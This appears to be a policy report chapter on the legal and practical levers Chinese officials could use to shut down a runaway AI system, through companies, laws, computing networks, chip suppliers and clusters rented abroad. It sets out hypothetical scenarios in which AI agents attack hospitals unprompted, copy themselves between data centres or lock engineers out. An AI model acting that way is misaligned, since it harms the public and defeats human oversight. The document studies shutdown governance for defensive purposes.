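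The party committee leads a state-owned company and discusses major decisions before the board does. The same person is usually both party secretary and chairman, so an order to shut down a China Telecom data centre could reach him through the government or the Party. This arrangement probably saves little time compared with a minister calling the chairman directly, but it leaves him unable to exploit disagreements between the Party and the board.

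A private company's party committee has a weaker official role. It is supposed to make sure that the company obeys the law and to look after party members and other staff, but it has no formal power to run the business. Its influence in an emergency would depend on what jobs its members held. A party secretary who was also head of cloud operations could carry out an instruction directly, without having to pass it on as a secretary in human resources would.

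Party members promise to obey the Party, but an engineer who tried to shut down a private company's cloud against his managers' wishes would also need the right credentials, and a well-run cloud limits how much any one person can switch off. He would also have to be sure that the instruction was genuine, since an attacker who wanted to take down Alibaba Cloud might well pretend to be a party official. Party members inside a company might be more useful as a source of early information. If an AI started misbehaving and the executives tried to keep it quiet, someone on the party committee could report it.

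### Summonses and guidance

Officials can also summon executives for a talk, a practice known as *yuetan*, or tell them informally what the government would like. Some of these talks have a legal basis, but companies take even informal ones seriously because they need officials for licences, approvals and contracts. In an emergency at a private cloud, this is probably the quickest of the four channels, because an executive at Alibaba, for example, can take a call and tell staff to begin shutting down machines before anyone has written a legal order.

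The informality is also a weakness. Engineers need to know which customer, model or data centre to stop, and an executive who gets a vague warning may interpret it as narrowly as he thinks the caller will accept. Several agencies regulate AI and telecoms, and they may not all want the same thing. A company can also misjudge how serious a suggestion is. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York although the CAC had reportedly suggested that it wait. Didi's managers apparently thought they could go ahead, and the government barred the company from taking new customers only after the listing.

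### The national computing network

All four channels work through people in a company. China is also building a national network to pool computing capacity, which might one day let officials act on the machines more directly. Companies and local governments built their data centres region by region, which left what Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) calls "islands" of computing with different standards. The network would connect them so that a company in Shanghai could use idle machines in the west almost as easily as it draws electricity. It is part of the national plan for 2026–2030, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). Beijing is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on new data centres over five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 24 Chasa's *Китай представи стратегия за по-дълбока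 интеграция на изкуствения интелект*.

Under the industry ministry's action plan for connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, common standards and labels should let national, regional and industry platforms list the "public" capacity of the leading computing companies by the end of 2026. By then, users should also be able to find machines across different owners, chip designs and regions. By 2028, most public capacity in the country should follow the same standards. The plan describes this effort as led by the market and promoted by the government.

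There are really several overlapping systems:

- The national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule 110,000 petaflops of capacity, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.
- The national supercomputing internet has a "core node" in Zhengzhou that offers more than 100,000 AI chip cards and handles scheduling, according to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026).
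- China Telecom's own scheduling platform, Xirang 2.0, covers 118,800 petaflops of AI computing, some of which belongs to other companies.

#### The technical hurdles

A few years ago the main worry was delay. Signals between distant data centres have to travel fast enough that users don't notice a lag, and many sites in western China missed Beijing's target of 20 milliseconds. That problem has eased. Huanqiu reports that the eight national computing hubs have "initially" met the target for connections between them, although this is little evidence of how smaller data centres far from any hub perform.

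Mixed hardware is still a serious problem. Developers cannot simply move software written for Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, which use different programming tools. Xirang 2.0 supports more than 20 types of chip, but a platform that can list and assign many types may still be unable to move a running job from one type to another. *智能算力服务研究报告* (April 2026), a report by the government research institute CAICT, still lists mixed hardware, network bottlenecks and the difficulty of matching supply with demand as constraints.

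In *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (Yang, 2026), Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, described matching tasks to computing resources as a very complex optimisation problem, because each task needs a different combination of computing and storage at different stages, and the distance to the data also matters. The same newspaper quoted Fang Lei, an executive at another supplier of computing, who thinks users should combine capacity from different clouds themselves because they care most about the cost. If companies like his get their way, the state will provide the connections and private customers will decide where each task runs.

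#### Could officials use it to stop an AI?

For now, the network would let the state schedule some workloads but give it only a limited way to stop them. A scheduler decides which machines get a new job. If officials control it, they can refuse to place a dangerous job, and they can probably cancel one that the scheduler started. But switching off the national scheduler would not affect a customer who rents machines directly from Alibaba, because that customer never goes through it.

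The national platform's coverage is also small. China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, so the platform's 110,000 petaflops would be about 7% of the total, or less if some of it is ordinary computing. The action plan covers only "public" capacity, which presumably leaves out the clusters that companies keep for training their own models. Local rules suggest that companies join by choice. The Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invited suppliers to connect to the city's platform and required them to apply, report their capacity and promise a stable service. Suppliers that join keep their own control planes, and the notice does not require them to let anyone else shut down their systems.

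Monitoring goes further than scheduling. The industry ministry announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This could save time in an emergency, since officials would know which data centres were big enough to run a dangerous model and whom to call. But they would still need the operator's help to find out what its customers were doing.

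Once most data centres use the network's common labels and connections, the government could also require them to accept a stop command. That would be a major change, because a central office would need credentials that work inside competing companies' systems, and anyone who stole them could shut down much of the country's computing. Pooling could also make some shutdowns harder, if designers let jobs move automatically to another building when theirs loses power.

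### Does ownership matter?

Scholars disagree about how well ownership predicts the state's control over Chinese companies. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue that it is a fairly poor guide, because the state has less control over state-owned companies than its shares suggest and more control over private ones. Large companies of both kinds depend on the state's favour for market access and subsidies, keep close ties with officials and carry out government policies. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the top 100 private companies had belonged to party or state bodies, such as legislatures and advisory councils.

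State Grid illustrates the first half of their argument. The government owns it, but its longtime head, Liu Zhenya, publicly opposed proposals to separate long-distance transmission from local distribution, and the 2015 power reform left the two together. A state-owned company can still have its own interests and enough expertise to defend them.

Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai think the relationship has changed since then. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021) they argue that the Party's political survival now matters more than economic growth. They point to the spread of party organisations inside companies, state investment in private companies and pressure on businesses to serve political goals. On this view, the line between public and private has blurred because the Party wants to be able to reach everyone.

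If either account is right, private ownership would not protect Alibaba for long if it openly defied Beijing in an AI emergency. But that conclusion is mostly about who would eventually win. The special shares that Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai cite show that the Party cares a great deal about what people watch and read. They are much weaker evidence that it can stop a particular machine, because most of the documented stakes are in media businesses. The political ties that Milhaupt and Zheng describe could also help a company resist, because a founder who sits in a legislature can lobby against instructions as well as receive them there.

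There is decent evidence that large private companies use the discretion they have. Tencent negotiated over which arm of the state would become its shareholder, and Didi went ahead with its listing. Private cloud companies also decide for themselves who gets computing power. When chips ran short in the spring of 2026, developers and cloud companies throttled services, rationed access and raised prices, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). The companies clearly have the operational control to cut customers off and are used to doing so, and they presumably chose whom to cut off for business reasons.

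These cases don't show that Alibaba would refuse an urgent order. Tencent was bargaining over a share sale with no deadline, and Didi had received only a suggestion. Most executives would probably give in quickly to a direct demand from the central leadership. The more realistic danger is a dispute over how much to shut down. Suppose officials want Alibaba to take its main AI model offline, and the company says it can fix the problem by suspending one customer. Alibaba would lose a lot of money from a full shutdown, but it would also know far more than the officials about what was happening, and it might be right. A state-owned cloud company would have less of its own money at stake, but its managers would also know far more than the officials. In either case, the officials would have to decide whether to trust the company's engineers or order the wider shutdown anyway.

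## Legal orders and the emergency chain of command in China

Chinese officials could use several laws to overrule a company's engineers. The wording of these laws is broad enough that officials could probably find a basis for almost any shutdown, though none of the laws was written for an AI that is out of control. The harder questions are who should give the order, how much the company has to shut down, and who may let it restart.

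### Cutting the network

Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows "temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions. The State Council, China's cabinet, has to decide on or approve the measures, which must be necessary to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major public-security incident. This provision was Article 58 in the 2016 law until amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Article 58 now covers summoning executives for a talk.

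Officials could use Article 60 to cut the lines into a data centre, which would protect outside computers but leave the AI running. The measures apply to a region, so nearby banks and hospitals might lose their connections too. The words "such as" might let the State Council order the data centres in a region to switch off, though that would be a broad reading of an article about communications. A provincial governor can't legally use Article 60 without the State Council's approval. This requirement makes a rash shutdown less likely, but getting approval takes time.

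### Orders to the operator

Article 57 is a better basis for stopping a particular AI. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, the authorities must require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading. That term covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so cloud companies and AI developers would both have to comply. Officials could reasonably argue that suspending a customer or withdrawing a model is a necessary measure.

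The article does not name the agency that makes the demand. Elsewhere the law puts the CAC in charge of overall coordination and leaves the telecoms ministry and the police to act within their own fields. It is also unclear which AI emergencies count as cybersecurity incidents. An AI that breaks into banks clearly qualifies, because the law defines cybersecurity partly as preventing attacks and intrusions, but a model that helps someone design a pathogen fits that definition much less well.

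The penalties for ignoring such an incident are light. The maximum fine for an operator that fails to carry out its emergency plan is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), which applies only if the consequences are exceptionally severe. The fines in the American Kill Switch bill are far heavier. The Cybersecurity Law lets officials suspend a business, close its website or revoke its licence, but mainly for other violations, such as leaving prohibited content online or failing to check users' real names. It therefore gives officials clearer grounds for closing a chatbot that produces banned political content than for closing one whose agents attack a hospital.

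Suspension as a penalty can also be slow, because China's general law on administrative penalties gives a company facing a suspension order five days to request a hearing before the order is imposed. In an emergency, officials would do better to present the suspension as a containment measure and deal with punishment later.

### Equipment and electricity

The Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, gives officials more direct power over equipment. After a natural disaster, an accident or a public-health emergency, the government leading the response can restrict the use of equipment, close premises and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. In a public-security incident, it can take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area, which would cover turning off a data centre.

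Officials would first have to fit the AI emergency into one of these categories. Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law helps by applying the Emergency Response Law to cyber incidents that cause a wider emergency. An AI attack that blacked out a city would qualify, but an AI quietly copying itself between data centres might not. Officials could still interpret the categories broadly if they were worried enough.

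The Emergency Response Law also requires officials to match their measures to the likely harm and, where they have a choice, to pick the option that does less damage to other people. This favours suspending one customer over cutting power to a building, but only if officials know which customer to suspend.

Article 59 also refers to the Work Safety Law, which contains an explicit power to cut electricity. If a company ignores an order to stop work and there is a real danger of an accident, regulators can have its power supply cut off. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, but not in an emergency. Legislators had mines and factories in mind, so officials could easily use the power against a data centre with a dangerous battery room, but would find it much harder to use because of a dangerous AI model.

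### Suspending a generative AI service

The AI-specific rules cover the least equipment. The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law with the service, cutting off their access if necessary. Officials punish providers mainly under other laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can order the provider to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

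The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public, so the suspension power does not cover a training run or an internal test. The Interim Measures would therefore probably not cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, and neither would the American Kill Switch bill. Chinese officials could still use Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law once the agents had attacked someone's network.

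| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Who must comply | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict communications in a region (Cybersecurity Law, Article 60) | State Council | A need to protect national security and public order, or a major public-security incident | Not stated; in practice, telecom operators | No realistic one against the State Council |
| Make operators contain an incident (Cybersecurity Law, Article 57) | Not stated; the CAC coordinates | A cybersecurity incident | Network owners, managers and service providers in mainland China | Official review or lawsuit |
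| Control equipment, premises or electricity (Emergency Response Law) | The government leading the response | A disaster, accident, health emergency or public-security incident | Organisations and people in the affected area | Official review or lawsuit |
| Suspend an AI service (Interim Measures) | The CAC and other responsible agencies | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one | Providers of generative AI to the mainland public | Official review or lawsuit, possibly after a hearing |

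The Cybersecurity Law has no appeal clause, so a company would have to challenge an order under China's general administrative law. It normally has 60 days to ask for an official review and six months to sue. Neither step usually suspends the order, and a central agency generally reviews its own decisions. An American company may also have to obey first and sue later, but it has a much better chance of winning against the US federal government. A Chinese company that thinks a planned order is too broad would do better to argue with officials before they issue it.

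### The four phases

The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. The authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, then contain the harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. For AI, that means writing and rehearsing a shutdown plan, watching for signs of trouble, stopping the system, and finding out what went wrong before restoring it.

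The leadership brought AI into this system in early 2025. The National Emergency Response Plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council released in February, lists AI security among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In April, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. The plan's list and the speech give officials no new legal powers, but they make it easier for an official to justify acting on an AI warning, since he can say he was doing what Xi asked.

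The system is weak on AI incidents because it starts with the local government. County governments handle ordinary incidents in their own territory, and when an incident crosses a boundary, the government above both areas takes over. This works well for a flood, but a company in Hangzhou might run a model on machines in Inner Mongolia while its AI agents attack hospitals in Guangdong. Only the State Council is above all three provinces, and local officials may not realise at first that the incident is national.

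Agencies also have their own emergency plans. The industry ministry's plan for data-security incidents, for example, puts a leading group inside the ministry in charge, under a national coordination mechanism. The CAC has more authority than an ordinary regulator because it is also a party office under another name. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists that office among the law's main drafters. Still, the CAC would have to work with the telecoms ministry and the police, which have their own responsibilities and contacts in the companies.

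### What the guide tells a provider to stop

The most detailed instructions for AI companies come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which adopted a guide to emergencies in generative AI services on 15 September 2025. TC260 prepared the guide to help carry out the Interim Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025).

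MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories. These come from an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents: malicious software, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failures, breaches of operating rules, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". In the standard, "abnormal behaviour" mainly means unusual access or traffic on a network, rather than a runaway AI. The guide concentrates on content, data and attacks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

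Providers grade an incident by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security could be Level 1, "especially major", and a mass leak of sensitive personal data could be Level 2, "major". Level 3 is "significant" and Level 4 is "general". Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately.

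Concordia AI lists the guide's containment measures as suspending the service and retraining the model. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes similar measures in the 2024 draft, "service suspensions or system adjustments". Suspending the service is sensible if a chatbot is giving out false medical advice, one of the draft's examples. But a provider can suspend its public service and leave the same model running for its own staff, with the weights still on its machines. Concordia AI found that the guide does not mention loss of control.

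The guide is also not binding. TC260's secretariat issued it as "practical guidelines", according to China Law & Practice's *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Under a separate 2025 national standard, providers should have a way to respond quickly to emergencies, but that standard is also only recommended. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. The guide and the standard probably have some force in practice, because many companies have to register their models before launch and have reason to show officials that they follow the advice.

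### One incident from alarm to shutdown

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou runs a popular AI assistant whose agents can use other software. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, some of the agents start breaking into hospital computers in several provinces, although no user asked them to.

1. An automated alert wakes the engineer on duty. The Cybersecurity Law requires her company to monitor its network and keep logs. Watching the model's inputs and outputs in real time, which is how she notices the agents, is only guidance.
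2. She calls the company's incident response team, which rates the attack as Level 1. The team and the rating both come from the guide. Since no category covers an AI acting by itself, they record it as a network attack.
3. The team activates the company's emergency plan, as the law requires. The law does not tell them how much to switch off. The manager on duty disables the agents' access to medical software and leaves the rest of the assistant running, because a full suspension would affect millions of users. Whether the engineer may overrule him depends on the company's own rules.
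4. The company reports the attack, which is also a legal duty. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a serious incident, and the authorities it reports to have half an hour to pass the worst cases on to Beijing. Other companies have four hours to tell the provincial CAC office, which then has one hour to tell the national office. If this company counts as an ordinary operator, Beijing may not hear for five hours. That is slow for an attack on hospitals, but much faster than the 15 days in the American bill.
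5. Officials work out who is in charge. The law gives the CAC the coordinating role, and the attack crosses provincial borders, so the central government should take over. But no published rule says which official decides whether to withdraw an AI model. The CAC, the police and the health authorities may all be calling the company by now.
6. A senior official phones the chief executive and tells him to take the whole assistant offline. Nothing written governs the call itself. If the chief executive asks for a legal basis, the official can cite Article 57 and send a formal order afterwards. The company must then take "necessary measures", but the article doesn't settle whether that means the whole assistant or only its agents.
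7. The company withdraws the assistant, but some agents are still running on machines that it rents from another cloud provider. Article 57 also binds that provider. If nobody there answers, the government leading the response can have the building's power cut under the Emergency Response Law, provided that it has classified the attack as an emergency of the right kind.
8. By Monday evening the company has found the fault and wants to restart. The guide recommends testing the service and reviewing the incident first. No text says who must approve a restart after an Article 57 stop. The company would be foolish to go ahead without asking, so in practice the officials who stopped it would probably decide.

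Binding law covers incident reporting and gives officials enough power to force a shutdown, while non-binding guidance covers most of what happens inside the company. The most important decision, how much of the AI to switch off, depends on a manager's judgment and then on a phone call with an official. This could work very quickly if the right official hears early and understands the problem, but it could also fail in the first hour, when only employees know about the attack and they have a commercial reason to keep the service running.

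### Proposals to fill the gaps

Zhang and colleagues call China's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness "underdeveloped". Current rules require checks before release and reports after incidents, but the checks mostly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require developers of the most advanced models to adopt "frontier safety policies". Under these policies, developers commit to testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and to taking specified safety measures if a model crosses a threshold.

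For the response phase, the paper proposes that developers suspend or restrict both public and internal access to critically dangerous models. Cloud companies could watch for signs that an AI is copying itself and withdraw its hardware. Chinese law does not currently require any of these measures explicitly. Restricting internal access would be a major addition because it would cover models the Interim Measures exempt.

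With a threshold agreed in advance, the manager in Hangzhou would not have to decide at 3 a.m. whether the attack was bad enough to justify a full shutdown. However, Zhang and colleagues say much less about emergencies already under way. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and they don't settle which official should order a shutdown. Their example of a company withdrawing access is Google's 2024 pause of Gemini's images of people, which did Google little harm compared with taking down a main product. They also accept that safety policies work less well against dangers nobody foresaw.

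Companies may not keep such promises unless the law requires it. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so when the paper appeared. Several Western signatories had not either. The paper also cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. These are good reasons to prefer binding rules, though regulators would still need to know enough to check the companies' tests.

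Chinese institutions are discussing stronger measures. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC, proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In September 2026 TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and in October Concordia AI covered experts' drafts of a national AI law. The framework's earlier versions were not binding, and the drafts have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

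## Chinese chip firms and computing rented abroad

In an AI emergency, Chinese officials would gain little by ordering a chipmaker to stop work, because a company that makes chips but doesn't run the cloud can only withhold things that data centres will need later.

New deliveries can be stopped within days. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, on its no-sell list in June 2025, a month after the US Commerce Department requested records from Nvidia. That limited Megaspeed's growth but did not affect the machines it already had.

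Withholding spare parts takes much longer to have an effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly half of them from faults in the chips or their memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 1% of its chips. Without software updates and technical support, a data centre would gradually develop more security holes and have more trouble running new kinds of model, but its existing software would still work.

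In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches. If that is true, neither Nvidia nor the American government can turn off a Chinese data centre through its Nvidia chips.

### The state's hold on the chip firms

The Chinese state owns stakes in three of the four main companies behind the country's AI chips. The figures below are approximate and date from the end of 2024.

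| Company | Role | Main holdings |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Manufactures chips for other companies | A state-owned telecoms equipment group, 15%; the national chip fund, 8% |
| Huawei | Designs the Ascend line of AI chips | A trade union committee, 99%; no declared state holding |
| Cambricon | Designs AI chips | Its founder, Chen Tianshi, 29%; an arm of the Institute of Computing Technology, 16% |
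| Hygon | Designs processors and AI chips | The computer maker Sugon, 28%; funds owned by the city of Chengdu also have shares |

The national chip fund, usually called the "Big Fund", gets its money from the finance ministry, state banks and other state bodies. It has raised money three times since 2014, most recently 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The Institute of Computing Technology belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. The institute also controls Sugon, so it has a large interest in both Cambricon and Hygon.

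None of these holdings is a majority, but the state is also the companies' most important customer. Under the 2 trillion yuan plan for new data centres, state-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of the sites, and at least 80% of the technology would have to be domestic, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. Nine Chinese AI chips recently passed a government security review that clears them for sensitive sectors. Huawei stands to gain the most from the plan, so it has good reason to cooperate with officials even though the state declares no shares in it.

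Through these holdings and contracts, the state can influence how many chips China makes, which designs SMIC manufactures and who gets the chips first. This gives it power over how much AI the country can run in two or three years. But to immediately stop an AI running on Ascend chips, officials would have to contact the data centre's operator, which would be Huawei only if the AI was in Huawei's own cloud.

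### What Beijing lets data centres buy

Beijing has given private companies a series of instructions about Nvidia's chips, and these are some of the best evidence of how well informal direction works:

- In August 2025 the CAC ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips, according to Liu (2025), in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*.
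- In September it told companies to end their tests and orders of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) reports.
- By November officials had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove any they had installed or cancel their orders, while officials would consider more advanced projects case by case, according to Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*.
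- In January 2026, officials told companies not to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, unless necessary, and told customs officers not to let it in, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*.
- In May, China banned imports of some Nvidia chips, Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* reports.
- By August, Beijing had relented somewhat. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, with limits on using them in China, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026).

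The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Operators had complained that Chinese chips used more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount removed one of their main reasons to refuse domestic chips.

The companies seem to have obeyed the instructions about purchases without a formal law or a public fight, even though by January they had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock. One person briefed on the January meetings told Reuters that the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". This compliance suggests that a phone call to Alibaba might work in an emergency.

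Stopping a purchase is easier than stopping a running AI. Customs officers could block the H200s at the border without the companies' cooperation, and a company that loses a delivery can still serve its existing customers. Only the November guidance required anyone to remove installed chips, and it applied to unfinished data centres. Reuters' sources didn't know whether the guidance applied nationally or only in certain provinces. Thubron notes that most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, so a strict reading of the guidance could have covered much of the industry.

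Despite the instructions, leading Chinese labs also kept relying on Nvidia's best chips to build their main models, especially in the early stages of training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Some large clusters in China use smuggled ones, although Beijing had told companies to stop the smuggling. A developer may not want to admit what chips it has, so officials who ask where a dangerous model is running may get an incomplete answer.

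#### Does this remove a foreign lever?

Domestic chips would make China less vulnerable to a halt in American deliveries. DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' sources. If that works, it would be good evidence that a Chinese lab can train a leading model without Nvidia. The research firm TrendForce expects ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together to ship over 66% more in-house AI chips in 2027 than in 2026, according to UDN's *研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓*.

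But foreign governments could still put pressure on China further back in the supply chain. SMIC relies on foreign machines to make advanced chips, and those machines need parts and servicing. New American rules also stop Chinese chip designers from using foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. TrendForce expects the four companies to have to compete for space in Chinese factories as a result. This kind of pressure works even more slowly than withholding finished chips. It could make China's AI industry smaller in 2028, but it wouldn't help anyone stop a Chinese AI in an emergency.

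### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting time on machines in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The institute made that estimate before the United States restricted the practice in November.

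The Indonesian case involves about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 32 racks. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker whose parent company is one-third owned by the blacklisted Chinese firm Inspur, sold them to the Indonesian telecom operator Indosat for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that INF Tech was not on the American blacklist. Tan thinks this many chips could adapt an advanced model but are far too few to train a new one.

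The Japanese case is much larger. Datasection, a former marketing-data company, owns about 15,000 Blackwell chips, many of them kept near Osaka, and Tencent reportedly uses a significant share of the total. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* reports that the contract goes through NowNaw, a Tokyo intermediary, and that Datasection was also planning a site in Sydney with tens of thousands of newer chips, mostly for Tencent. Datasection has never named its big customer. UDN's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及* reports that when Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive whether it was Tencent, he would neither confirm nor deny it.

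### Who could stop a rented cluster?

If an AI that Tencent was running on the Osaka chips started attacking Japanese companies, four parties could try to stop it, and the Chinese state would no longer be the obvious one to contact.

Datasection, the operator, could act fastest because it owns the machines. Its staff could presumably cut off the customer through the control plane or turn the servers off. But a company with one dominant customer has a strong reason to make sure a shutdown is necessary first. The contract reportedly lets Datasection withdraw if American rules change, but nobody has reported whether it can withdraw in an emergency. The intermediary could also cause delay, since Datasection's night staff may not know whom to call at Tencent.

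Chinese officials could call Tencent's executives, and Tencent's engineers could stop their own computing jobs remotely. This would probably work if the company still controlled the AI. If Tencent had lost control, or the AI had locked its engineers out, Beijing would have to ask the Japanese for help, because it would have no authority over Datasection and no way to cut the power in Osaka.

Beijing can also influence what Chinese companies run abroad before anything goes wrong. Tencent had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle for five years, in a deal worth an estimated $7 billion. According to a Financial Times report, Oracle cancelled the deal after American officials raised concerns, and senior Guangdong officials visited Tencent to ask it to support domestic chips. Reuters could not verify the report (*Oracle abandons $7 billion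 Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). Pressure from both governments worked against the deal, so it is unclear whether Guangdong's request alone would have ended it.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has also proposed treating overseas deployment of certain advanced models as a technology export. The draft covers models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Companies that use their own overseas infrastructure could get automatic licences, so models on rented machines appear likely to face more scrutiny. Under the draft, Beijing would know which models were abroad and have a legal reason to demand their return, but officials would not gain access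 to the machines.

As the host state, Japan could send officials to the data centre and have the power cut. A host state can also put pressure on operators before an emergency, as Malaysia did in November 2026. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, the Malaysian trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host or serve any of them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Malaysia has 117 data centres, and the government approves their investments, so it can probably get the operators' attention quickly. But the instruction listed companies by name, and an operator that deals only with an intermediary might not realise that one of them is the real customer.

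The American government has the weakest physical connection to the Osaka cluster but the most detailed rules for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough to cross the threshold. INF Tech's cluster has about seven times that many, and all of Datasection's 15,000 chips would be about 45 times the threshold.

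The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre needs a licence to start using them for a Chinese customer above the threshold, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threat would worry an operator that wants more chips, but it is far too slow for an emergency, and an operator with no plans to expand could ignore it for a while.

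The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the House's bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but the bill has not become law. A foreign operator might therefore challenge the rule. But BIS also gave itself a new power to send "is informed" letters to individual companies, like the one that took Fable 5 offline. An operator that depends on Nvidia might well obey such a letter and dispute it afterwards, as Anthropic did. In a real emergency, the US government would probably do better to call the Japanese government.

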